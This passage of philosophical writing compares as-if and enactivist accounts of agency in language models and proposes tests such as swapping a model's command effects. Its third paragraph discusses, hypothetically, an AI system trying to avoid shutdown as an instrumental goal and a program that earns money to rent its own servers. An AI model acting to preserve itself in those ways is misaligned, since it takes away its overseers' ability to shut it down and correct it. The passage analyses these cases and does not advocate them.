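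Researchers could test such a description with a method adapted from Kenton and colleagues. They could swap the effects of two commands that a model uses, let it detect the change, and see whether it switches commands. A switch would support as-if agency, but it would not show that the model maintains itself, since the heating controller that learned to leave its cooling unit off passed the same kind of test without doing so.

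An experiment that separated the two accounts would have to test whether a system's actions keep the system itself going. Disabling a bacterium's sugar receptors tests this. An ant colony collapses if a biologist stops it from foraging, but a language model is unchanged if an engineer prevents it from finishing its task. A company might withdraw a model that failed often, but the model's survival would then depend on other people's purposes, as a corkscrew's does.

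Attempts by a model to avoid being shut down would not settle the matter either. Fourie lists self-preservation among the goals that an AI system might pursue as a means to its assigned ones. An as-if account could count such attempts as evidence of a goal, but an enactivist would also ask whether the system would stop running if it did nothing. A program that earned the money to rent its own servers, and lost them whenever it earned too little, would stop. The enactivist could then object only that the program did not make or repair the hardware it ran on, as she does with the vacuum cleaner. Barandiaran and Almendros doubt that systems like present language models could ever have a living body, but they do not rule out a genuine digital form of agency.
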